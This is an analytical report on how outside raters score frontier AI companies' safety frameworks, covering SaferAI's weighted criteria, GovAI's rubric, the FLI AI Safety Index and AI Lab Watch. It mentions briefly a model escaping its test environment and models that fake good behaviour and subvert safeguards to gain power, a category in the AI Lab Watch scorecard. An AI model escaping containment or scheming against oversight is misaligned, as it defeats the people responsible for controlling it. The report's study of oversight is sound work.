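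The Attorney General would still have arguments. OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and the governance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions. A court might treat at least that appendix as part of the legal framework. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything OpenAI says, in any document, about managing catastrophic risk. If the company claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework and knowingly did not, the claim itself could be a violation.

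The February complaint would be harder to make under the newer text, whatever a court decided. The newer text doesn't list misalignment safeguards as a requirement for tier 2 hacking ability, so a critic would have to argue that OpenAI's safeguards were not "appropriate".

### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

A company that can be fined for breaking an exact promise has a reason to make a vague one. Some evidence suggests that companies respond this way, but it is weak.

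OpenAI's two frameworks are the most direct comparison. They describe nearly the same levels of hacking ability, and the one not named for legal compliance attaches firmer actions to them. But OpenAI wrote that firmer text in April 2025, before California passed SB 53, and did not weaken it when it published the second framework. xAI removed its numerical limits while SB 53 was in force, though it may have had other reasons.

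The timing of other changes suggests that the law is not the only cause. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in August 2025, and Google DeepMind removed its example of a doubling in research speed that September, both before California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September. The companies could have anticipated regulation, since legislators had introduced the bill in January, but competition or technical doubt would explain the changes equally well. Promises can also be vague when nobody can enforce them. The White House commitments carried no penalties, yet in one of them companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children.

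OpenAI also made one of its most exact promises, the 30-minute deadline for dismissing a security alert, in August 2026, after the law took effect. It announced that rule separately from its governance framework. The law may therefore encourage companies to put exact promises in voluntary documents more than it discourages them from making such promises. A better test would compare how wording changed at companies above and below the $500 million revenue line, before and after January 2026. The readers grading the wording should not know which company wrote it or when.

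Regulators can discourage vague commitments by requiring a minimum level of detail. *Trust but Verify* lists how detailed frameworks must be among the choices California still has to make. New York's new office could use its rules to require a named test, a required action and a person who decides for every threshold. Companies would still choose their own limits, but a framework that left those items blank would violate the rules.

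## How does SaferAI turn a framework into a percentage?

The most detailed published scores for safety frameworks come from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Its researchers score a framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, then take a weighted average. In the study that Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, Anthropic ranked first of twelve companies with 34%.

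That score is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI. The Future of Life Institute says SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The marks and weights below come from the study, which explains the method in full. Of the five leading developers in the study (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), only OpenAI still appears to use the framework the researchers scored.

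### What the researchers read

The researchers scored only the text of each framework. In SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, they had also counted model cards and research papers. They stopped because a framework is a lasting commitment, while a model card may describe something the company did once. Counting those documents also gave large companies more chances to earn marks, because they publish far more than small ones.

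Because of this choice, a company can miss out on credit for work it has done. In 2022, Anthropic published research on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Anthropic did not commit to this in version 2.2 of its policy, so it got 0% for finding unknown risks. Scoring only the written policy is reasonable in a study of commitments, since Anthropic could have dropped the practice without breaking its policy, but the score doesn't measure how the company behaves.

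One researcher gave the first marks for three of the four parts of the score, and a second gave them for governance. Two others then reviewed every mark. The team read more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words explaining the marks. The explanations include suggested improvements for each company and quotations, so readers can check the passage behind a mark.

The reviewers started from a colleague's scores, and the team discussed them until little disagreement remained. So, unlike Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, this process doesn't show how often two people scoring separately would agree.

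SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it would have been better for someone outside SaferAI to score G42.

### From a passage to a mark

The researchers could choose from seven marks.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the subject |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges the subject, with almost no detail |
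| 25% | It covers part of the subject, and the details are sparse |
| 50% | It has a structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | It covers the subject in substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | It covers the subject comprehensively, including unusual cases |
| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues wanted to distinguish a company that ignores a subject from one that mentions it in passing.

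SaferAI scores each criterion against a checklist. For the pause clause, a company should commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it cannot show that its safeguards meet the required level. It should also explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model already in use. OpenAI got 50% on this criterion because it promises to halt development at the Critical level but has no rule about withdrawing a released model.

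Discretionary language lowers a mark, so "we will" scores higher than "we may". Stelling and colleagues explain that a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger appears, which is difficult if the company has not committed to those plans. For some criteria, they accept a third-party audit as another form of accountability.

As one example, the researchers say xAI lost marks for its incident-handling procedures because it changed "would" to "may". In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), which lists marks on SaferAI's criteria from July 2025, xAI had 75% for these procedures. In the study it has 50%, which lowers its overall score by about 0.4 points. But OpenAI's mark on the same criterion also fell by 25 points, from 50% to 25%. OpenAI had not changed its framework, so the researchers may have become stricter.

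Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's pause clause 50%, the same mark as OpenAI's promise to "halt further development". xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances, which Stelling and colleagues call heavily hedged. Under SaferAI's own rule about discretionary language, xAI should probably have scored lower than OpenAI.

### How much each criterion counts

The criteria fall into four groups, which SaferAI calls dimensions. Each is worth a quarter of the total:

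- Risk identification (9 criteria) covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation (15 criteria) covers its risk tolerance and the thresholds based on it.
- Risk treatment (21 criteria) covers safeguards and the testing of models and safeguards over time.
- Risk governance (20 criteria) covers who decides, who checks them and what the company discloses.

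The dimensions have equal weight, so a criterion usually counts for more if its dimension has fewer criteria. Within each dimension, Stelling and colleagues weight each item by how important they think it is for managing risk. Multiplying the weights at every level gives a criterion's share of the total.

| Criterion | Calculation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the main risks in the research literature | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5.0% |
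| Publishes a model of how each risk could lead to harm | 25% × 40% × 40% | 4.0% |
| Has an internal process for finding unknown risks | 25% × 20% × 70% | 3.5% |
| Will pause if safeguards are inadequate | 25% × 65% × 20% | 3.3% |
| Uses external auditors | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.5% |
| States risk tolerance as probability times severity | 25% × 35% × 80% × 33% | 2.3% |
| Sets numerical thresholds for risk indicators | 25% × 65% × 30% × 45% | 2.2% |
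| Will not interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 25% × 50% × 10% × 15% | 0.2% |

The last criterion has so little weight that a company has almost no reason to improve on it for the sake of its score. All twelve companies got 0% on it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy now lets reviewers in a full external review publish their criticisms, subject to confidentiality. If SaferAI raised Anthropic's mark from 0% to 75% for this, its overall score would rise by about 0.14 points.

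### Anthropic's risk analysis score, step by step

Anthropic got 21% for risk analysis and evaluation. The calculation starts with its key risk indicators (KRIs), the signs of how large a risk is. Anthropic's marks were 50% for describing its thresholds, 25% for putting numbers on them, and 0% for monitoring changes in risk outside the company. The weights are 45%, 45% and 10%:

0.45 × 50 + 0.45 × 25 + 0.10 × 0 = 33.75, or about 34%

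The key control indicators (KCIs), which show how well safeguards work, have three parts. For security, Anthropic got 50% for describing what its safeguards must achieve and 10% for putting numbers on it. These count equally, which gives 30%. It got the same marks for safeguards against misuse. For safeguards against loss of control, it got 10%. The weights are 35%, 35% and 30%:

0.35 × 30 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.30 × 10 = 24%

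The next step adds two more marks. Anthropic got 10% for justifying why its safeguards would keep risk within its tolerance, and 50% for its pause clause:

0.30 × 34 + 0.30 × 24 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.20 × 50 = 29%

Risk tolerance comes last. Anthropic got 25% for describing the harm it wanted to prevent, and nothing for stating a probability, for combining probability with severity, or for the way it chose the limit. That works out at 7%. SaferAI gives tolerance a weight of 35% and everything in the previous step 65%:

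0.65 × 29 + 0.35 × 7 = 21%

Averaging this with Anthropic's other three dimensions (26%, 41% and 49%) gives its overall score of 34%.

The pause clause supplies 10 of the 29 points in the third step. Anthropic has since withdrawn its unilateral promise to pause. If its mark for that clause fell to zero and nothing else changed, its score for risk analysis would drop from 21% to about 15%, but its overall score only from about 34% to 33%. The change to Anthropic's policy that critics cared about most would therefore barely affect the total. A real score for version 3.4 would also have to account for everything Anthropic added, such as Risk Reports.

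Some of the other published subtotals do not match the marks. Naver's three marks for risk indicators are 10%, 0% and 0%. The stated weights produce a subtotal of 4.5%, but the results table gives 15%, which no weighted average of these marks could reach. The subtotals for risk indicators are too high for eight of the twelve companies, including Meta, which is listed at 33% but should be at 25%. The subtotals for loss-of-control safeguards are mostly a point or two too low. These errors change no company's overall score by more than about half a point, and anyone can find them because SaferAI published the marks and weights.

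### When outside verification replaces other evidence

SaferAI lets a company earn marks for its safeguards in two ways. The company can define the safeguards precisely and give evidence that they will be good enough, or it can promise strong verification by a third party. SaferAI uses whichever score is higher.

Anthropic got 50% for precision and 25% for evidence on its security measures. SaferAI weights these at 60% and 40%, which gives a combined score of 40%. The mark for third-party verification replaces the combined score if it is higher, but Anthropic's was 25%. If Anthropic had promised verification good enough for 75%, its overall score would have been about 1.5 points higher. The same rule applies to safeguards against misuse, but not to those against loss of control.

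This rule makes sense for security, because a company that publishes every detail of its defences may help thieves. Outsiders could instead rely on an auditor who had seen the details. However, the rule did not change any of the twelve scores. No company scored more than 25% for third-party verification of either kind of safeguard, and none scored higher for verification than for its own descriptions and evidence. G42 came closest on misuse, with 25% for verification and 30% for its own description.

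### The scores

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
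| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

On the marking scale, the median score of 18% lies between barely acknowledging a subject and covering part of it. Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it has removed a third of the risk, and it should not be read as a failing grade. Stelling and colleagues, who based the criteria on work by Campos and colleagues, call the criteria aspirational and think low scores may be natural in a field this young.

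Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI means very little. OpenAI got 75% for covering the main risks in the literature, and raising that score to 90%, the next mark up, would close most of the gap.

Marks within a single framework also vary widely, which the overall score doesn't show. Amazon's total is only 18%, but it has the best mark for security measures, 74%, because its framework covers them in nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards. Anthropic earned the only 100% among the 780 individual marks, for promising to repeat its tests both every six months and whenever effective compute grew fourfold.

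Google DeepMind and Meta score below the median on governance, while G42 is second. G42 names the members of its governance board and promises annual external audits. Google DeepMind's framework does not name the bodies that apply its internal controls, though those controls may well be stronger than G42's. Stelling and colleagues suggest that large companies may not have written their existing corporate governance into their frameworks.

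### The peer ceiling

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best mark any company earned on each criterion. On security thresholds, for example, G42 scored highest (90%) for describing how secure a model must be at each capability level. Google DeepMind scored highest (50%) for making those levels measurable, because it refers to RAND's security levels. The two criteria count equally, so a company that matched both scores would get 70%. The best actual result is Google DeepMind's 63%.

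A company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median. This is probably the most useful number in the study, because a company can more easily dismiss a comparison with nuclear power as unrealistic than a promise that a competitor has already made.

Reaching 54% may not be easy. Sixteen of the 65 best marks come only from companies outside the leading five, and these companies may face less pressure to keep their promises. A practice that suits one company may also not work at another. The 54% ceiling is probably a little too high, because the highest of twelve marks will sometimes be one the researchers gave too generously.

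The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, at 55 points, and narrowest in risk analysis, at 22. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem in governance is adoption, since most companies have not copied the risk committees and internal audits already used in banking or aviation. Risk analysis may need methods that nobody has invented yet.

That explanation fits some risk analysis criteria better than others. Nobody knows how to calculate with much confidence the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. But a company doesn't need new science to ask regulators or the public how much risk it should accept, and the highest score for doing so is Google DeepMind's 10%.

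### What the frameworks leave out

No company got more than 10% on nine of the 65 criteria, so copying competitors would hardly help there.

One of the nine criteria is a risk tolerance stated as probability multiplied by severity, and every company scored 0% on it. Meta scores highest on risk tolerance overall, at 22%, because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. OpenAI gives figures for severe harm, in deaths and dollars, but does not say what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), another sheet from July 2025, xAI scored 50% on this criterion, when its only framework was the February draft. That was the highest score in the industry, and it fell to 0% within months.

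Companies also lack ways to find risks they have not thought of. Nine of the twelve got 0% for this, and Amazon, G42 and Nvidia got 10% for brief references to new or emerging risks. To earn a high mark, a company must search for unknown risks before releasing a frontier model and explain what time, expertise and access the searchers had. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework included a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk, but nothing comparable in version 2 earned a mark.

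Companies score lowest on safeguards against loss of control, with a median of 6%. OpenAI scores highest, at 30%. It lists conditions that would make a model safe enough, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but the researchers regard these as goals, not measurable tests. For full marks, a company would have to say at what capability level it will need such safeguards and why it expects to have them by then. The science is immature, but a company could still publish dated milestones for its research, which would show whether it was falling behind.

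Stelling and colleagues also report that no company sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. This seems to overlook xAI's August 2025 limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted queries. They gave xAI 0% for such targets but 10% for numerical risk indicators, so they may have treated the limit as a capability threshold. Under SaferAI's own definition, however, it is a control indicator.

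### The limits of the method

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores will be too low for a company with careful staff and a short framework, and too high for one that writes detailed promises and ignores them. Outsiders would need independent audits to tell these companies apart.

The scores also reflect whether a process exists rather than how good it is. A company can set a capability threshold so high that a dangerous model never reaches it and still get a good mark for having a clear threshold. It can also get credit for promising an external audit, then hire an auditor who knows little about AI. A higher score therefore doesn't show that a company is safer, although Stelling and colleagues expect better frameworks to reduce risk.

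The third limit they acknowledge is that the marks depend on judgement. Two reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage covers "part" of a subject or covers it "moderately", which decides whether the mark is 25% or 50%. The earlier sheets give some idea of how much this matters. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that SaferAI's July round covered frameworks published that year. For OpenAI and Meta, those were the same texts that Stelling and colleagues scored later.

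The table compares the July marks, including those in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), with the study's.

| Part of the score | OpenAI, July 2025 | OpenAI, study | Meta, July 2025 | Meta, study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering known risks | 30% | 63% | 13% | 18% |
| Modelling how risks lead to harm | 36% | 18% | 69% | 41% |
| Risk identification as a whole | 27% | 32% | 33% | 23% |
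| Turning a risk tolerance into thresholds | 44% | 34% | 43% | 29% |
| Risk governance as a whole | 38% | 35% | 15% | 15% |

OpenAI's mark for covering known risks more than doubled, which alone adds over three points to its overall score. Meta's score for risk identification fell by ten points. Neither company had changed its framework, but SaferAI had simplified some criteria between the two assessments, merging five on unknown risks into two, and it may have revised the checklists behind others. The rest of the difference must come from researchers interpreting the same text differently.

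This makes it harder to use the scores to track progress, which is one of SaferAI's aims. xAI's score for risk identification rose from 5% to 22% after it replaced its draft framework, and a 17-point rise is probably too large to come only from a change in marking. A ten-point change in one dimension could come from marking alone. SaferAI could distinguish changes in a framework from changes in marking by having the same researchers score the old and new versions together, without knowing which came first.

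## How do expert panels and other rubrics grade the companies?

SaferAI scores frameworks against a checklist with fixed weights, but other raters leave more to the graders' judgement. Graders using GovAI's rubric assess whether a framework would work and whether the company would follow it. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index averages the grades of an expert panel, and AI Lab Watch is one person's scorecard. Both also cover companies' conduct, so a company can gain or lose marks for things its framework never mentions.

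### GovAI's seven criteria

Alaga and colleagues wrote GovAI's rubric in 2024, when only four companies had published frameworks. They made its seven criteria more concrete with 21 indicators, each a question for the grader.

| Criterion | What the grader asks | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework, if followed, keep risks acceptable? | Causal pathways; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
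| Robustness | Does it account for uncertainty? | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | Difficulty; competence; resources |
| Compliance | Will the company's staff do what it promised? | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| Empowerment | Do the people who carry out the framework have the means to do so? | Access to resources; autonomy |
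| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? | Expert review; implementation audits |

"Robustness" is vague, but the stress-testing indicator gives a grader something to look for. The company could list worst-case scenarios and check whether the framework would handle each, or hire outsiders to challenge the framework's assumptions. OpenAI might have learned from such an exercise, before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, that its framework had no trigger for a model that escapes its test environment.

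GovAI's credibility criterion also addresses a weakness of SaferAI's method, which can reward a clear threshold even if it is set too high. A grader using GovAI's rubric would check whether the reasoning connecting the threat to the threshold, the test and the safeguard is plausible, and would find that it fails if the threshold is too high.

Credibility and feasibility can conflict. Alaga and colleagues suggest that the ideal framework might nearly forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. Such a framework could get an A for credibility and an F for feasibility, since nobody knows how to do the verification, while a lax framework could get the opposite grades.

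### Grades from A to F

Graders give a framework one of six grades, from A to F, on each criterion. To earn an A, the framework must fully satisfy the criterion, leave only marginal room for improvement, and reflect effort that is clearly "commensurate with the stakes". A C means that the framework satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable weaknesses and reflects effort just short of that level. An F means that almost every part needs work.

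These definitions tie effort to results, but the two may not go together. A company could work very hard on safeguards against loss of control and still have major gaps because the science is immature. The rubric leaves unclear which grade such a company should get.

Alaga and colleagues advise against combining the seven grades, because the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. They say a framework with Fs for credibility and robustness and As for the other five criteria would not deserve praise. If an A counted as 5 points and an F as 0, that framework would average about 3.6, between a B and a C.

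For anyone who does want a total, they suggest grouping the criteria into effectiveness (the first two), adherence (the next three) and assurance (the last two), then multiplying the three weighted scores. A zero for effectiveness would make the total zero. However, the weights don't affect the ranking, because together they multiply every company's total by the same number. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise its score to a higher power.

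### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and colleagues propose three ways to apply the rubric. The cheapest is a survey in which independent experts, preferably more than 20, grade each criterion and explain their grades. The organisers then report the average grade and how much the experts disagreed.

A Delphi study starts with the same survey. Participants then see the combined grades and anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and may change their answers. This lets people persuade one another with good arguments, but the process takes much longer, and participants may defer to the most eminent person in the room.

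In an audit, the graders also see confidential material. They can interview staff and watch safety tests, but they depend on the company's cooperation and will probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements.

The choice matters because much of the rubric concerns things outsiders can't see. A survey participant can judge whether a commitment is clear, but can only guess whether the safety team is free from interference by the product team. Alaga and colleagues think audits would be particularly useful for assessing credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment, four of the seven criteria. METR's team inside Anthropic has roughly the access such an audit would need. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should also help with compliance, but the law does not require auditors to assess whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it.

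Nobody appears to have graded a real company with the rubric and published the results, though the paper contains sample grades for five hypothetical frameworks. The workload is probably one obstacle, since an expert who graded the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study would have to give 84 grades and explain each one. Alaga and colleagues concede that different graders may reach inconsistent results, and that a company can learn from the rubric what to improve but not how.

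### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests that companies actually ran on their current flagship models.
- Current Harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the published policies.
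- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers company structure and whistleblowing.
- Information Sharing (10) covers transparency, incident reporting and lobbying.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including system cards, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They arranged it by indicator and sent it to seven reviewers, along with background on the relevant laws in China, the European Union and the United States.

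Reviewers give each company one letter grade per domain rather than grading each indicator, and they decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute assigns domains by expertise, so not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so the four indicators on frameworks together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

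The panel includes machine-learning professors, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Sharon Li of Wisconsin, and governance specialists, such as Robert Trager of Oxford. The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Some have strong public views. David Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement the institute published with the results. Sneha Revanur is president of Encode, whose general counsel disputed OpenAI's claim that its framework was ambiguous about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Experts usually have opinions about their subject, but this is a reason to want to see each reviewer's grades, which the institute keeps confidential. If one reviewer gave a B and another a D, readers would see only a C and would not know that the reviewers had disagreed, or whether they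 disagreed about facts or priorities.

The institute is also an advocate and has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A careful company could reasonably disagree with that policy. The effect on the total score is probably small, because this is one of ten indicators in one domain.

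### The company survey

Little public information exists on some subjects in the index, so the institute also sent each company 35 questions in April 2026. Nearly half were about whistleblowing policies. Others covered outside testing before release, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams. The institute also asked whether outside evaluators had financial or other ties to the company.

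Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies had also taken part in the previous edition, which graded eight companies.

Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, so a company that doesn't respond can get a lower grade for that alone, and its silence also leaves gaps in the evidence. But disclosure can work against a company too. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said that the testing finished only after a period of broad use by its staff. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use. The reviewers could not tell whether other companies did the same or worse.

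The institute cannot independently verify what companies say, and assumes that their official reports are truthful. It names this as a significant limitation.

### The overall results

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
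| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

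The institute's scorecard gives OpenAI a C overall, but the results text gives it a C+. The C is consistent with how the institute graded Anthropic, whose score of 2.66 counts as a C+ because it falls just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-.

Anthropic leads in every domain except Risk Assessment, where reviewers praised OpenAI for testing a broader range of risks. No company scored above a D+ in Existential Safety. Reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" for keeping control of much more capable AI. They credited those companies mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers.

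An advantage of expert judgement is that reviewers can mark a company down when its conduct contradicts its documents. For example, the institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but reviewers lowered Meta's governance grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. Such conduct would not have affected the score in SaferAI's study.

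Reviewers judge less consistently when they have little evidence. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have no clear whistleblowing policies and no reported cases of retaliation. Some reviewers thought there was "not much to evaluate", while others gave weight to the absence of reported incidents. Both reactions are understandable, but a fixed rule would have treated a lack of evidence the same way each time.

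Since the December 2025 edition, OpenAI has fallen from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta has risen from D to D+. Comparisons between the editions need some care because the institute kept 35 of its earlier indicators but added two to the Current Harms domain, on safety incidents and military use. Reviewers criticised xAI in that domain over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of minors, so part of xAI's fall may come from the broader criteria.

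### The grades for safety frameworks

The Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's four dimensions and draws on evidence SaferAI supplied, but the institute's reviewers decide the grades. Agreement between the two ratings is therefore weaker confirmation than if the two organizations had gathered evidence separately.

The institute gives reviewers a short description of each grade. A B means a robust framework with defined thresholds and oversight and only minor gaps. A C framework outlines risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds or detail about governance. A D framework is vague, and an F means the company has no credible framework. Reviewers gave the following reasons for their grades:

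| Company | Grade | Documents listed | What reviewers credited | What they criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2; Frontier Compliance Framework | The most detailed definitions, thresholds and threat models; a responsible officer; outside reviews | Withdrawal of the unilateral promise to pause |
| OpenAI | C+ | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Overall quality close behind Anthropic's | Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group; requirements may change with rivals' behaviour |
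| Google DeepMind | C | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Security levels based on RAND's scale | Unclear who decides; no audit; pause commitments effectively void |
| Meta | C- | Frontier AI Framework 1.1; Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | Strong threat modelling | Undisclosed thresholds; weak coverage of chemical and biological risks; no board power over deployment |
| xAI | D | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Some useful threat modelling and thresholds | No defined decision-maker or oversight body, so its thresholds are "effectively non-binding" |

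The criticism of Meta's thresholds applies more to chemical and biological risks than to cyber risks. Under version 2 of its framework, Meta uses scores on a simple set of hacking challenges, followed by a harder set, to help decide whether a model is high-risk. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta promises automated tests, red-teaming and human studies, but discloses no performance threshold.

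One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic has the highest grade. Under SaferAI's method, a company that gets no points for the pause clause loses at most 3.3 points out of 100. The index has no such limit, so a reviewer could treat the lost promise as one flaw in a detailed document or as the failure of its main purpose. Readers can't tell from the B- how many reviewers took each view.

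Reviewers also criticised every developer for leaving itself free to apply its framework less strictly if its rivals take less care. This is true of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not of xAI, whose August 2025 exception depends on a model's benefits rather than on competitors.

The grades for companies without frameworks are hard to reconcile with the institute's own scale. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have all signed a set of Chinese industry commitments, but none has published a framework. By the scale's written definition, all three should get an F. DeepSeek did, but Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a D- because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams, which are worth having but are not frameworks. As a result, xAI, which had published numerical limits, finished only one step above Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

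The choice of documents also affects the results. The list includes Anthropic's compliance framework but not OpenAI's equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May. That document covers more kinds of risk, so including it might have improved OpenAI's grade. The list also omits xAI's December 2025 text. Anthropic's B- is for version 3.2 of its policy, which the company has since amended twice.

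### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch is a website where Zach Stein-Perlman tracks what AI companies do about extreme risks. His scorecard lists actions that would improve safety and gives companies credit for taking or preparing to take them. The Future of Life Institute says the scorecard was last updated on 15 September 2025, which was before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and OpenAI released Astra.

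An archived copy of AI Lab Watch (2025) from July of that year shows seven categories. The three highest-scoring companies had these marks:

| Category | Weight | What companies should do | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Test for dangerous capabilities, and prepare to check how models behave when the stakes are high | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and subvert safeguards to gain power | 3% | 8% | 2% |
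| Boosting safety research | 14% | Do and publish research, and help outside researchers | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | Prepare to stop catastrophic misuse by customers | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Prepare to protect weights and code from the most capable state attackers | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | Report incidents, risks and capabilities | 35% | 13% | 32% |
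| Planning | 6% | Plan for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon and are hard to make safe | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Weighted score | 100% | | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Meta scored 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%.

About 21 of Anthropic's 27 points come from risk assessment and safety research. Research also contributes a lot to Google DeepMind's score. A rating based only on frameworks would miss this work unless the company had promised it there.

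Scheming and extreme security make up a third of the scorecard's weight, but Anthropic earned only about one of the 33 points available for them. These categories cover protections that companies will need for more capable models. They became more urgent in November 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. Anthropic may have improved its security since July 2025, but nobody has updated the scorecard since then.

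Stein-Perlman weighted each category by its importance for safety and by how much the available evidence revealed about it. A category can therefore have a low weight because it is hard to measure, even if it matters a great deal. He calls the marks and weights "largely judgment calls" and says he stands behind the words more than the numbers.

Readers questioned the scores when Stein-Perlman launched the rebuilt scorecard. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted, "I don't feel great about the numbers". One commenter asked why the site then showed so many of them, and another asked what a score of 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and conveyed real information. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of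 prose.

That is a fair defence of the individual marks. A reader who sees 68% for research and 3% for security knows where to look next, even if neither figure is exact. The total of 27% is less useful because it combines the two. Stelling and colleagues define each mark in words, which makes it easier to interpret, but their totals have the same problem.

### The methods compared

The index's evidence on safety research comes partly from AI Lab Watch, and its framework criteria come from SaferAI, so these three ratings overlap. They differ more in who judges the companies and how much of the reasoning readers can check.

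| | SaferAI | GovAI rubric | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the graders read | The framework only | The framework and, in an audit, confidential evidence | Frameworks, system cards, research, benchmarks, news and survey answers | Public information about companies' actions and plans |
| Who judges | SaferAI's researchers | Outside experts or auditors | Seven experts | Zach Stein-Perlman |
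| Scale | 0 to 100% | A to F for each criterion | A+ to F, converted to 4.3 to 0 | 0 to 100% |
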